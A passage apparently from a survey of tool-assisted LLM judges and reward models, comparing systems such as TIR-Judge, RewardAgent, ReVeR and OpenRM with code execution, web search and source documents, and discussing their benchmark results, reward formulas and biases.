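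Themis learned by imitating written examples. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, let the judge try things out instead. Their TIR-Judge has one tool, a Python interpreter. It writes some reasoning and a program, reads the program's output, and continues until it gives a verdict. Training then assesses the whole attempt with three rewards, each 0 or 1:

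- The correctness reward $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label.
- The format reward $R_f$ is 1 if the scores, verdict and code appear in the required format. For queries about safety or general helpfulness, the judge must also have used no tool.
- The tool reward $R_t$ is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the judge made at most three calls.

They combine as

$$R = R_c \times \bigl(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\bigr),$$

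where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict thus earns 0 however neat the code is, a right verdict with a flaw in its code or format earns 0.1, and a right verdict without such a flaw earns 1.

The judge makes eight attempts at each query, and training makes the attempts with above-average reward more probable. Suppose that two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.1 and four earn 0. The average is 0.275, so training makes the two flawed attempts that earned 0.1 less probable, even though their verdicts were right. If no attempt had earned 1, those two would have been above average and become more probable. The judge therefore learns to be right first and to use its tool cleanly later. The rule against tools on safety and helpfulness queries serves the same purpose as the questionnaire of Findeis and colleagues, but it also discourages a useful calculation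 when a request for general advice needs one.

Xu and colleagues used about 26,000 preference pairs. One version of the judge, TIR-Judge-Distill, first imitated about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, alternated between reinforcement learning and training only on its own successful attempts. The table shows accuracy when the judge compares two responses. PPE Correctness contains pairs with checkable answers, and IFBench contains instructions with explicit constraints, such as a word limit.

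| Benchmark | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B with interpreter, no extra training | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 77.9% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% |

Without training, the interpreter lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, much as plain tool access had not helped GPT-4o. Training reversed this, but the last column combines the effect of the tool with that of 26,000 training pairs, so it overstates what the tool adds. Xu and colleagues separated the two by training another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and following instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

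An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows why code helps. The query asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's program found 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, but the second was not all in capitals, so the judge picked the first. Qwen 3 8B, which counted by reading, got 23 and 20, then picked the second response on the grounds that it had more.

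An interpreter can't look up a date, though, and this shows in the results on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 84.1% on mathematics, compared with 74.9% for Claude Opus 4, a far larger model that led the leaderboard at the time. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, while Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. Their averages over all subjects were closer, at 73.4% and 76.5% respectively.

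### Adding scores together

TIR-Judge and the system of Findeis and colleagues weigh the evidence in words. RewardAgent, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe, uses a sum. The reward for a response $y$ to a query $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y).$$

$r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model trained on earlier preference data. Each $a_i$ is the score from one checking agent, a language model with a fixed checking procedure. $A_x$ is the set of agents that the system picks for the query. $\lambda$ and the $w_i$ are weights, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

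A language model acts as the router, reading the query and a short description of each agent, then selecting one, both or neither. Unlike the questionnaire, the router doesn't use the responses. This takes less compute, but it can miss a false claim in a response to a query that doesn't seem to call for facts, such as a request for a birthday toast.

One agent checks facts by identifying the key contradiction between the two responses, writing a search query about it, gathering evidence, and scoring both responses. If two biographies of Curie differ only in the date of her first prize, the agent looks up only that date, whereas the fact-checker of Findeis and colleagues would search for every claim in both. This saves searches, but the agent overlooks any mistake that both responses share. By default, the evidence comes from the language model's own memory, with Google as an option.

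The other agent checks explicit constraints. It lists the constraints in the query, writes a small Python program for each, and repairs any program that crashes. Each program returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's score is the average of these results.

With GPT-4o mini in all the language-model roles and no outside source of facts, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and IFBench. ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% and GPT-4o mini alone 45.9%. Some of the gain must therefore come from the checking procedure itself. When Peng and colleagues replaced the fact-checking agent with a single score from the same model, accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 73.1% to 54.0%. RewardAgent averaged 70.3% when it used Google to check facts, slightly less than when it relied on the model's memory.

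They also measured how much routing errors reduce performance by comparing the router with an ideal one that always calls the agent suited to the benchmark.

| Model behind RewardAgent | Benchmark | Own router | Ideal routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | IFBench | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 66.4% | 79.5% |
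| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | IFBench | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Routing errors lower GPT-4o mini's scores by two to four points. They lower Llama 3 8B's by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench. Llama 3 8B's 52.9% on JudgeBench is close to the 51.9% that ArmoRM scores alone, which suggests that the router seldom called the fact-checking agent when it should have. With ideal routing, Llama 3 8B outscores GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, so a small model may be capable of checking facts but poor at recognizing when to check them. For a developer with a small judge, fixing the route by task would be safer than letting the model choose it.

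The sum has a weakness too, because weights of 1 count the scores equally only if their scales are similar. Take the query "When did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?" and two responses, "In 1903" and the long paragraph that gives 1911. The scores below are invented. In every row, the reward model scores the paragraph higher by the same margin relative to its scale, while the fact-checking agent gives the true answer its top mark and the false one its bottom mark.

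| Reward-model scale | Factuality scale | "In 1903" | 1911 paragraph | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | "In 1903" |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 1911 paragraph |
| 0 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 8 + 1 = 9 | "In 1903" |

Changing only the units of the opinions changes which response wins. In the second row, the agent finds the mistake, but the false answer still becomes the preferred response.

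The third row matters because Peng and colleagues describe the factuality score as running from 0 to 1, while their published prompt specifies a score from 1 to 10. If the prompt's scores are added unchanged, a response that breaks every constraint in the query loses one point, the same as for a one-point drop in factuality. Anyone rebuilding RewardAgent should first put the scores on a common scale, or choose the weights using pairs with known labels. Peng and colleagues mention weights that adapt to the query as future work.

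How far RewardAgent trails TIR-Judge depends on the task. Xu and colleagues rebuilt RewardAgent around Qwen 3 8B and measured 65.6% on PPE Correctness, ten points below TIR-Judge-Zero 8B. On IFBench, which Peng and colleagues designed, the rebuilt RewardAgent scored 67.0%, two points below TIR-Judge-Zero 8B.

### Putting firm rules before graded qualities

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) describes ReVeR, a tool-assisted judge that avoids the problem of scales by ranking some criteria strictly above others. One model reads only the query and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. It marks each criterion as a hard rule, which a response either meets or breaks, or as a principle, which a response can meet to some degree. A second model, the judge, then scores one response at a time against the rubric.

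The judge can run Python, with at most three programs per response. It is supposed to use them for criteria that a program can settle, such as a word count, and to decide the others by reading. A hard rule scores 0 or 1, and it scores 0 if the judge lacks evidence. A principle scores between 0 and 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $\bar{p}$, its total is

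$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

Since $\bar{p}$ is at most 100, the second term is always less than 1. A response that meets three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles gets 3.10, so it beats one that meets two hard rules and averages 100, which gets 2.99. In RewardAgent's sum, a high enough score from the reward model could have reversed that ranking.

One test query required the response to contain the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge ran a program that counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. The judge scored them 3.10 and 2.00, respectively, and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, had written the same rule for itself but picked the wrong response every time, with the responses in either order.

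Under the strict ranking, a mistake about a hard rule matters a lot, because no amount of quality can make up for it. The ranking also treats all hard rules equally, so breaking a comma rule counts as much as giving a false date if the rubric lists both as hard rules. Because Python is the only tool, the judge still has to decide from memory whether the date is false.

Scoring each response on its own also removes position bias, since the judge never sees the two together, but it allows ties. Between 41% and 42% of the benchmark pairs tied on the hard rules, and on those pairs the principles favoured the right response only 58–59% of the time, not far above guessing. Most of ReVeR's ability to tell good responses from bad seems to come from the hard rules.

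Both of ReVeR's models have 4 billion parameters and learned from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and Wang had the larger model write rubrics and judgements without seeing the preference labels, so the smaller models don't learn to justify an answer given in advance. They then kept only the 30,310 pairs, out of 41,388, whose scores agreed with the labels.

Across eleven sets of benchmark pairs, ReVeR averaged 68.1%, compared with 57.0% for the same 4B model before training, 66.3% for the 8B Rubric-ARM, and 71.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ReVeR did best on explicit instructions. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions it reached 59.3%, while a 32B judge without tools reached 69.5%. TIR-Judge, whose only tool is also an interpreter, shows a similar pattern.

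Further training made the judge more accurate but the criteria worse. Liu and Wang rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to the labelled answer, and average accuracy rose by one point, to 69.1%. But the rubrics became less like those human experts had written for the same queries. On instruction-following queries, their agreement with the expert rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1, on a measure that combines how many expert criteria they covered with how many of their own criteria matched an expert's. A tie earned no reward, and graded principles break ties more often than yes-or-no rules do. The writer therefore replaced some hard rules with principles about general qualities such as accuracy, and dropped requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. A program could have checked many of the dropped rules.

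### Checking the verdict instead of the response

A judge that knows the facts can still be swayed by something else, and none of this evidence corrects that. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues therefore train a separate model, a reasoning-based bias detector, to examine the verdict. The detector reads the query, the responses, the verdict, the judge's name and the definitions of four biases, then writes an analysis that ends with "yes" if it finds bias or "no" if it doesn't. If the answer is "no", the verdict stands. If it is "yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

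If a judge picks the 1911 paragraph on Curie, the detector might respond that the judge probably mistook length for quality. This feedback is useful if the judge has learned the date but gave it too little weight. If neither model has learned the date, the second verdict is still a guess, though perhaps one less influenced by length.

To measure bias, Yang and colleagues altered examples without changing which option was right, then counted how often eight judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one. The judges were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all used without tools.

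| Bias | Alteration | Right verdicts that became wrong, as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Cut the correct solution down to its final answer | 31.3% |
| Sentiment | Gave the correct option a sad or frustrated tone and the others a happy one | 15.0% |
| Position | Swapped the two responses | 12.9% |
| Bandwagon | Claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong option | 12.5% |

A detector with 8 billion parameters raised the judges' accuracy on the altered examples by an average of 18.5 points. The largest gains were on length, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 20.2% to 92.0%.

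Llama's 92% accuracy on the altered examples with the detector looks too good. Yang and colleagues also report consistency, the share of examples on which the judge is right both before and after the alteration, and here it was only 44.0%. Since Llama was wrong on just 8% of the altered examples, it can have been right on at most 52% of the originals. It did far better when the correct answer was a bare number beside a long wrong solution than when the two were similar in length. Part of the gain may come from favouring short answers, which would replace one length bias with another.

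Yang and colleagues tested the detector for this kind of shortcut. On a new set in which the longer answer was always correct, a detector trained only on yes-or-no labels fell to zero accuracy, while the one trained to write out its reasoning stayed accurate. The second detector therefore doesn't simply flag every long answer. But the test measured only the detector's own labels, not whether its analysis helps the judge reach better verdicts.

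The detector helped only modestly with position bias. GPT-4o was right in both orders on 54.4% of pairs without the detector and 61.0% with it, but its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.3%. The detector receives the responses in only one order, so it has to infer from the text whether the order influenced the judge. Running the judge again with the responses swapped tests this directly and needs no extra model.

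## Web search and source documents as evidence

If a question has a one-line answer, a judge with a search engine can look it up. A long answer is harder to check because it may contain twenty statements, only one of them false, and searching for the whole text would mostly return pages on its general subject.

### Checking one claim at a time

The usual solution is to check each statement separately. Findeis and colleagues adapted their fact-checking tool from SAFE, a 2024 method for scoring long answers one at a time. Take this invented reply to a question about Marie Curie:

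"Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris to study. Her research on radioactivity earned her a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A second prize followed in 1911, and she shared it with her husband, Pierre."

The tool splits the text into single facts and rewrites each as a self-contained claim, mostly by replacing words like "she" and "it" with names. It then searches for each claim and decides whether the results support it.

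| Self-contained claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. | Biographies agree. | Supported |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris to study. | Biographies agree. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | The list of winners names her, Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | The list names her for chemistry. | Supported |
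| Marie Curie shared her 1911 Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie. | She won it alone. Pierre died in 1906. | Not supported |

The rewriting matters most in the last row. A search for "she shared it with her husband" would be useless, and a search for "Curie shared Nobel Prize with husband" would return pages about the 1903 prize, which the couple did share. Even a search for the full sentence will return some results about 1903, so the model has to check the year.

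SAFE also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues dropped this step because they consider a false claim a fault even if it is irrelevant. They left the final judge to decide how much each claim matters.

Mistakes in checking add up over a long response. If the checker wrongly rejects one true claim in twenty, a response with twenty true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. If both responses in a pair have false alarms, a single real error no longer stands out.

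### How much search added on long answers

Findeis and colleagues tested the system on their pairs with planted errors. They had taken 100 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for detailed factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each, usually of about five sentences. They then added one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, to one answer in each pair and tried to leave the style alone. They also corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other answer. In one pair, about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight, and both read equally smoothly.

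Without tools, GPT-4o reached 63% agreement using the simple prompt and 78% using the detailed one. The fact-checking system raised these figures to 81% and 80%.

The detailed prompt alone, without search, achieved 15 of the 18 points in the first gain. The 81% and 80% figures describe almost the same system. Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs and final decisions for both, and changed only the ordinary judge used when the tools don't seem useful, which rarely happened on these pairs. The most informative comparison is therefore between that system and the best judge without tools, which scored 78%. The difference is only two or three of the 100 pairs, too few to show that search helped a well-prompted judge.

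The human annotators' agreement of 76.83% excludes the 18% of pairs they called ties. Settling those ties by coin toss would lower it to about 72%. The three annotators were not experts, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue affected them. The judges beat people here on a narrow task, spotting a wrong detail in a fluent text, and might not do so when judging which answer is more useful.

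Web search added little on short answers because judges without tools already did well enough to leave little room for improvement. The test used 400 pairs of answers, each at most about a sentence long, from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

### Training a judge to search

The fact-checker follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge, OpenRM, to decide what to look up. OpenRM started as Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. It reads a question and two long answers, then writes out its reasoning. It can pause to search Wikipedia or arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and read the results before continuing, until it picks an answer. Its prompt instructs it to stop searching after two failed attempts. The copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so OpenRM can't use it to check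 anything that happened later.

Hu and colleagues trained OpenRM by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\, R_{\text{tool}}.$$

$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the judge chose the right search tool and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sign function is 1 when $R_{\text{EM}}$ is positive and 0 when it is zero. The judge therefore receives a reward of 1.5 for a right verdict with the right tool, 1 for a right verdict without it, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

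When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, OpenRM tended to skip the search and answer from memory, and its accuracy fell. When they rewarded tool use even when the verdict was wrong, it searched too much.

The training set has about 27,000 pairs, and nobody had to label them by hand. For each pair, a language model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document became the preferred response. The label therefore depends on how an answer was produced, and an answer from memory can be just as good. Some pairs may also contain clues to the label. In one example from Hu and colleagues, about classifying French literary texts, one answer opens by saying that the provided information does not discuss the subject. A judge could learn to reject such answers without looking anything up.

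They tested OpenRM's accuracy on 2,000 new pairs made in the same way.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with search | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |
| RM-R1 7B, trained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
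| OpenRM 7B | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

DeepSeek's 33% on medicine is well below the roughly 50% expected of a judge that merely lacked the knowledge, so DeepSeek must have systematically preferred the answers written without the document. Those answers may have looked more complete, or many of them may have been better and the labels wrong. In either case, OpenRM had 27,000 examples from which to learn which kind of answer was labeled better, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek had none. Training on the same pairs also raised RM-R1, a judge without search, from 54.2% to 68.0%. The 91.3% therefore probably reflects both better use of evidence and familiarity with the way the pairs were made.

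OpenRM's very large lead appears only on pairs built like the ones it trained on, and its results on other benchmarks are more modest. It averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, another set of comparisons, while RM-R1 without the extra training averaged 70.5%. But RRM-7B, a judge of the same size without tools, averaged 78.1%. OpenRM reached its score with relatively little training data, while RRM-7B needed 420,000 pairs. Hu and colleagues also found that RRM-7B's training data overlapped with RewardBench, so its score may be inflated.

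A search can also contribute little to the verdict. In one printed example, OpenRM compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searched Wikipedia, found material on Slavic influences that fitted the first answer, and picked that answer because it was more detailed. The verdict matched the label, but the printed reasoning includes no check of any claim in the second answer.

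### When evidence makes a judge worse

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the effect of evidence by giving a judge the same text with and without its source. In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the response said that the retrieved passages didn't make this clear. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when given only the response. When it also had the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

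One test of giving judges the source document used 1,100 claims, each labelled for whether the document supports it. Judges were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they pass, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet using a better model hardly made up for a missing document. This is partly because nobody can reliably tell whether a document supports a claim without reading it. The result matters most for preference pairs made of summaries or answers about a given text, because a strong judge's general knowledge can't replace a document it has never seen.

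Giving the judge more material does not always help. Many projects already have a reference answer for each query and might show it to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 632 sentences from news summaries that people had checked for errors, using a correct, human-written summary of the same article as the reference.

| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
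|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| News article | 0.769 | 31% |
| News article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article improved its balanced accuracy, but adding a correct reference summary removed about three quarters of that gain. Kumar and colleagues attribute this loss to the variety of good summaries an article can have. If the reference leaves out a detail that another summary includes, the judge tends to mark the detail as unsupported, even though the article confirms it. The researchers also suggest, only as an interpretation, that comparing two short summaries may be easier than finding the right passage in an article.

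Two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures, but they used the same articles and the same judge. The effect also depends on the task. On questions with one correct answer, the judge reached 0.919 with the reference answer alone, 0.852 with the background text and 0.645 with neither. It is therefore sensible to give a judge the answer "1903" when it checks the date of Curie's first prize, but risky to have it check a biography of her against another good one.

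*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when judges rated a model's plans for calling a series of software tools. A program provided the scores that the judges were supposed to match. Seeing a correct plan helped some judges, such as QwQ-32B, but lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute the drops to over-anchoring, in which a judge sticks too closely to the reference and penalises workable plans that order the steps differently.

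That explanation doesn't fit well with how the program scores order. It also compares the calls with the reference, position by position, so a judge that copied the reference's order ought to agree with the program more. Their different scoring scales might explain the drop instead. If two of five calls are swapped, the program gives 0.6 for order, but the judge can give only 0, 0.5 or 1. A strict judge that gives 0 is then further from the program's score than a lenient one that gives 1. The prompt without a reference made full marks the default.

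Verma and colleagues also showed the judges a correct plan for an unrelated task. Gemini's agreement on the medium and hard queries was the same as with the right plan, 86.4% and 78.9%, compared with 92.1% and 84.6% with no plan. They take this to confirm anchoring. But if Gemini had compared each plan with an unrelated one, it would have failed nearly all of them, and its agreement should have fallen much further. It seems more likely that simply having a reference made Gemini mark more strictly.

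Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the wrong source by replacing the passages behind a response with passages of similar length from another query. The judge then made 20.9 false complaints per error-free response, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. It also found 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% with no source, but they think this was mostly luck, since a judge that complains about more text will hit more errors. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less damage, lowering the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. For a search tool, missing the right page is therefore worse than returning some irrelevant pages with it.

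An open web search can miss the right page even when plenty has been written on the subject. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) wrote everyday claims about US Supreme Court decisions and asked GPT-4o whether the Court's rulings supported them, refuted them, or had once supported them but were later overruled. On 500 test claims, GPT-4o was right 60.0% of the time without web search and 57.4% of the time with it. The difference of 13 claims could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that search didn't help. Search also slightly lowered the score for citing the right cases, but this score penalises any case outside a fixed list of 3,299, and the open web contains many others.

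Law is hard to search because people and courts use different words. Someone might say that the Court banned school prayer, while the ruling says that officials may not compose an official state prayer. A page can also become outdated when the Court overrules a decision, but it may still look like good support for the old rule. A more specialised search might do better. When Putta and colleagues trained a small retrieval model on their own claims, the share of relevant cases covered by its first result rose from 30% to 54%. They didn't test whether this also improved GPT-4o's verdicts.

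### Whether a tool's answer counts as evidence

Even when the search finds the right page, a language model still has to read it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a system can treat a weakly supported claim as well supported just because it passed through a trusted interface, even though no step added a new observation or a validated rule of inference. They call this semantic laundering. In their example, a model calls a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool is just another language model, but the system records its reply, "High risk", as an observation.

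Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into observers, such as sensors and database queries, computations, such as sorting and filtering, and generators, such as language models. They hold that a system should never treat a generator's output as an observation. They also offer a theorem, which rests on three assumptions:

- The system treats claims from the main model and from its tools as interchangeable.
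- It accepts any tool's output as an observation.
- Claims written by a language model can affect which other claims it accepts.

If a system mistakes guesses for observations, one model's claim can be justified by another model's claim, which makes the justification circular. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a stronger model can't fix this. Their theorem follows easily because its second assumption already includes the mistake. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much the circularity matters in practice.

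RewardAgent's fact-checking agent improved accuracy even when its "evidence" came from a language model's own memory, which is the practice Romanchuk and Bondar object to. A check can evidently improve verdicts without any new observation, perhaps because a narrow question brings out knowledge that the model doesn't use when it compares two long texts.

Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that a checking model can be accurate on average without its verdict being justified in a given case. That reply has some force when the checking model shares the generator's errors, because its approval of a false date looks the same as a correct verdict.

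A fact-checker that searches the web gets new observations from the search engine, so the system as a whole doesn't fit the definition of laundering. But finding a statement on a page doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. The model that reads the page is also a generator, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't verify information from the web beyond that model's judgement. Suppose the model reads a page about the 1903 prize and wrongly concludes that Marie Curie shared her 1911 prize with Pierre. The final judge then sees the same green tick as it would for a properly checked claim.

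A language model's verdict on a claim can still be informative. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and the model rejects 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. A rejected claim then has a 64% chance of being false (0.08 out of 0.125), while an accepted claim has only about a 2% chance. This calculation requires knowing the model's error rates. Measuring them takes claims that people have established as true or false in some other way. Checking the verdicts with a second language model isn't enough, because its error rates would also have to be measured.

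Keeping the evidence attached to the verdict also helps. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free response, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Anyprefer's merging step could lose this information. If the merged text kept each passage and its source, the judge or a person auditing the pairs could see that a page cited for the 1911 prize was about 1903.

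## Code execution, calculators and image analysis

A wrong result from a program, such as 5 when the right answer is 3, is harder for a judge to misread than a web page. Judges can test code, arithmetic and word limits this way. The test is the weak point, because a language model usually writes it and decides what the right answer should be. Images are harder to test because the tools that analyse them are also models and make mistakes.

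### Turning a response into a test

To test code, the judge works out from the query what the program should do, writes inputs with the output it expects for each, runs the program on them and compares the results with the expected outputs. Findeis and colleagues leave these steps to OpenAI's code interpreter. They instruct it to act as a coding expert checking a student's work and to think of unit tests, small tests that each check one behaviour. The interpreter can run code several times, but only its last conclusion reaches the final judge.

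Suppose the query is "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list." Here are two invented responses:

```python
def second_largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the second-largest distinct value in a single pass."""
    largest = runner_up = float("-inf")
    for n in numbers:
        if n > largest:
            largest, runner_up = n, largest
        elif n > runner_up:
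            runner_up = n
    return runner_up
```

```python
def f(a):
    return sorted(set(a))[-2]
```

The first program has a description, clear names and an efficient method, so a judge that only reads the code could easily prefer it, but the results of three tests don't support that preference.

| Input | Expected | Polished program | Plain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 7] | 7 | 7 | 7 |
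| [-1, -5, -3] | -3 | -3 | -3 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 3 |

When the polished program reaches the second 5, it stores 5 as the runner-up, because 5 is larger than the current runner-up but no larger than the largest number so far. The plain program removes duplicates first and gets 3. The two programs give different results only on the last test, so a judge that wrote just the first two tests might still choose by appearance.

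The program checks a sum by recalculating it from the numbers in the query. An exact comparison suits a count or a yes-or-no answer, but it would reject 3.14 when the program calculates 3.1416. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) therefore has a model choose for each question whether to require an exact match or allow a small numerical error. This method needs a reference answer, which new queries often lack.

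Formatting rules are the easiest to check. If a query asks for a story of 120 to 150 words, a program can split the text at the spaces and count the words. "Well-known" could count as one word or two, but this matters only for stories close to either limit.

### Competition programs

Findeis and colleagues tested their code tool on 310 pairs of solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. They used only competition problems, the hardest kind. The correct program in each pair came with the dataset, and the other came from GPT-4, which they sampled until they had a failing program for every problem.

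Without tools, the judges chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time. Code execution raised agreement from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the detailed prompt.

Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so without code execution these judges systematically preferred the wrong program. Reversing every verdict of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have given 69%, nearly as good as running the code. Execution raised accuracy by 40 or 34 points over the judges' earlier scores, but by only 21 or 22 points over guessing. Even with it, the judges picked the wrong program in more than a quarter of the pairs. They had to write their own tests, while the dataset's tests had already exposed all of GPT-4's failures.

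Findeis and colleagues suggest that self-preference may explain the scores below 50%. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs, and the judges were all GPT models. But the correct programs also look different from GPT-4's. The one in their printed example replaces Python's standard input function with an iterator, which contest programmers do for speed, while GPT-4's program reads its input in the usual way. Any judge might prefer the more conventional code. A judge might also misunderstand a problem the same way GPT-4 did and so find GPT-4's program correct.

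One could separate these explanations by having GPT-4 and a model from another developer, such as Claude, each write failing programs for the same problems. Judges from both families would then compare these programs with the contest solutions. If every judge prefers the failing programs regardless of which model wrote them, style is the likely cause. If GPT judges mainly prefer GPT-4's failing programs and Claude judges mainly prefer Claude's, the cause is either self-preference or mistakes that the judge and the writer share. Comparing pairs of correct programs, one from each model, would help distinguish these two causes, because there would be no mistakes for the judges to miss. Findeis and colleagues ran none of these comparisons, so self-preference remains a guess.

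### Sums that a calculator can't settle

The mathematics tool did much worse on its hardest test. Findeis and colleagues took the 116 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset that GPT-4o got wrong, and paired each reference solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. The tool-assisted judges' agreement with the correct preference stayed near 56%. GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every version with tools.

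One of these problems shows why a calculator may not help. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant, brings in $10.50 a year and costs $3 a year to look after. When will its owner start earning money? Both solutions subtract 3 from 10.50, divide 90 by 7.50 and get 12. The wrong one gives this as the answer, while the reference solution adds a year, because after 12 years the owner has only broken even. The arithmetic in both solutions is correct, so recalculating can't reveal the mistake. The judge has to understand the question, which GPT-4o had already failed to do.

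This is a harsh test because the problems are ones that the model writing the checking program got wrong. With only 116 pairs, a result of 56% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Findeis and colleagues checked the set against publicly reported errors in GSM8K and found two wrong labels, then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no more. On the two mislabelled problems, the system with tools preferred the correct solution and was marked wrong, which lowered its score by less than two points.

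They got a much better result on RewardMATH, which has 483 problems. For each problem, they drew the wrong solution at random from nine available ones, and they did not limit the set to problems that GPT-4o fails. Tools raised agreement from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the detailed one. Although the figures with tools come from a single run, the contrast suggests that executing code helps when the judge can set up the calculation correctly but might make a mistake carrying it out.

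### How a test can spoil a right verdict

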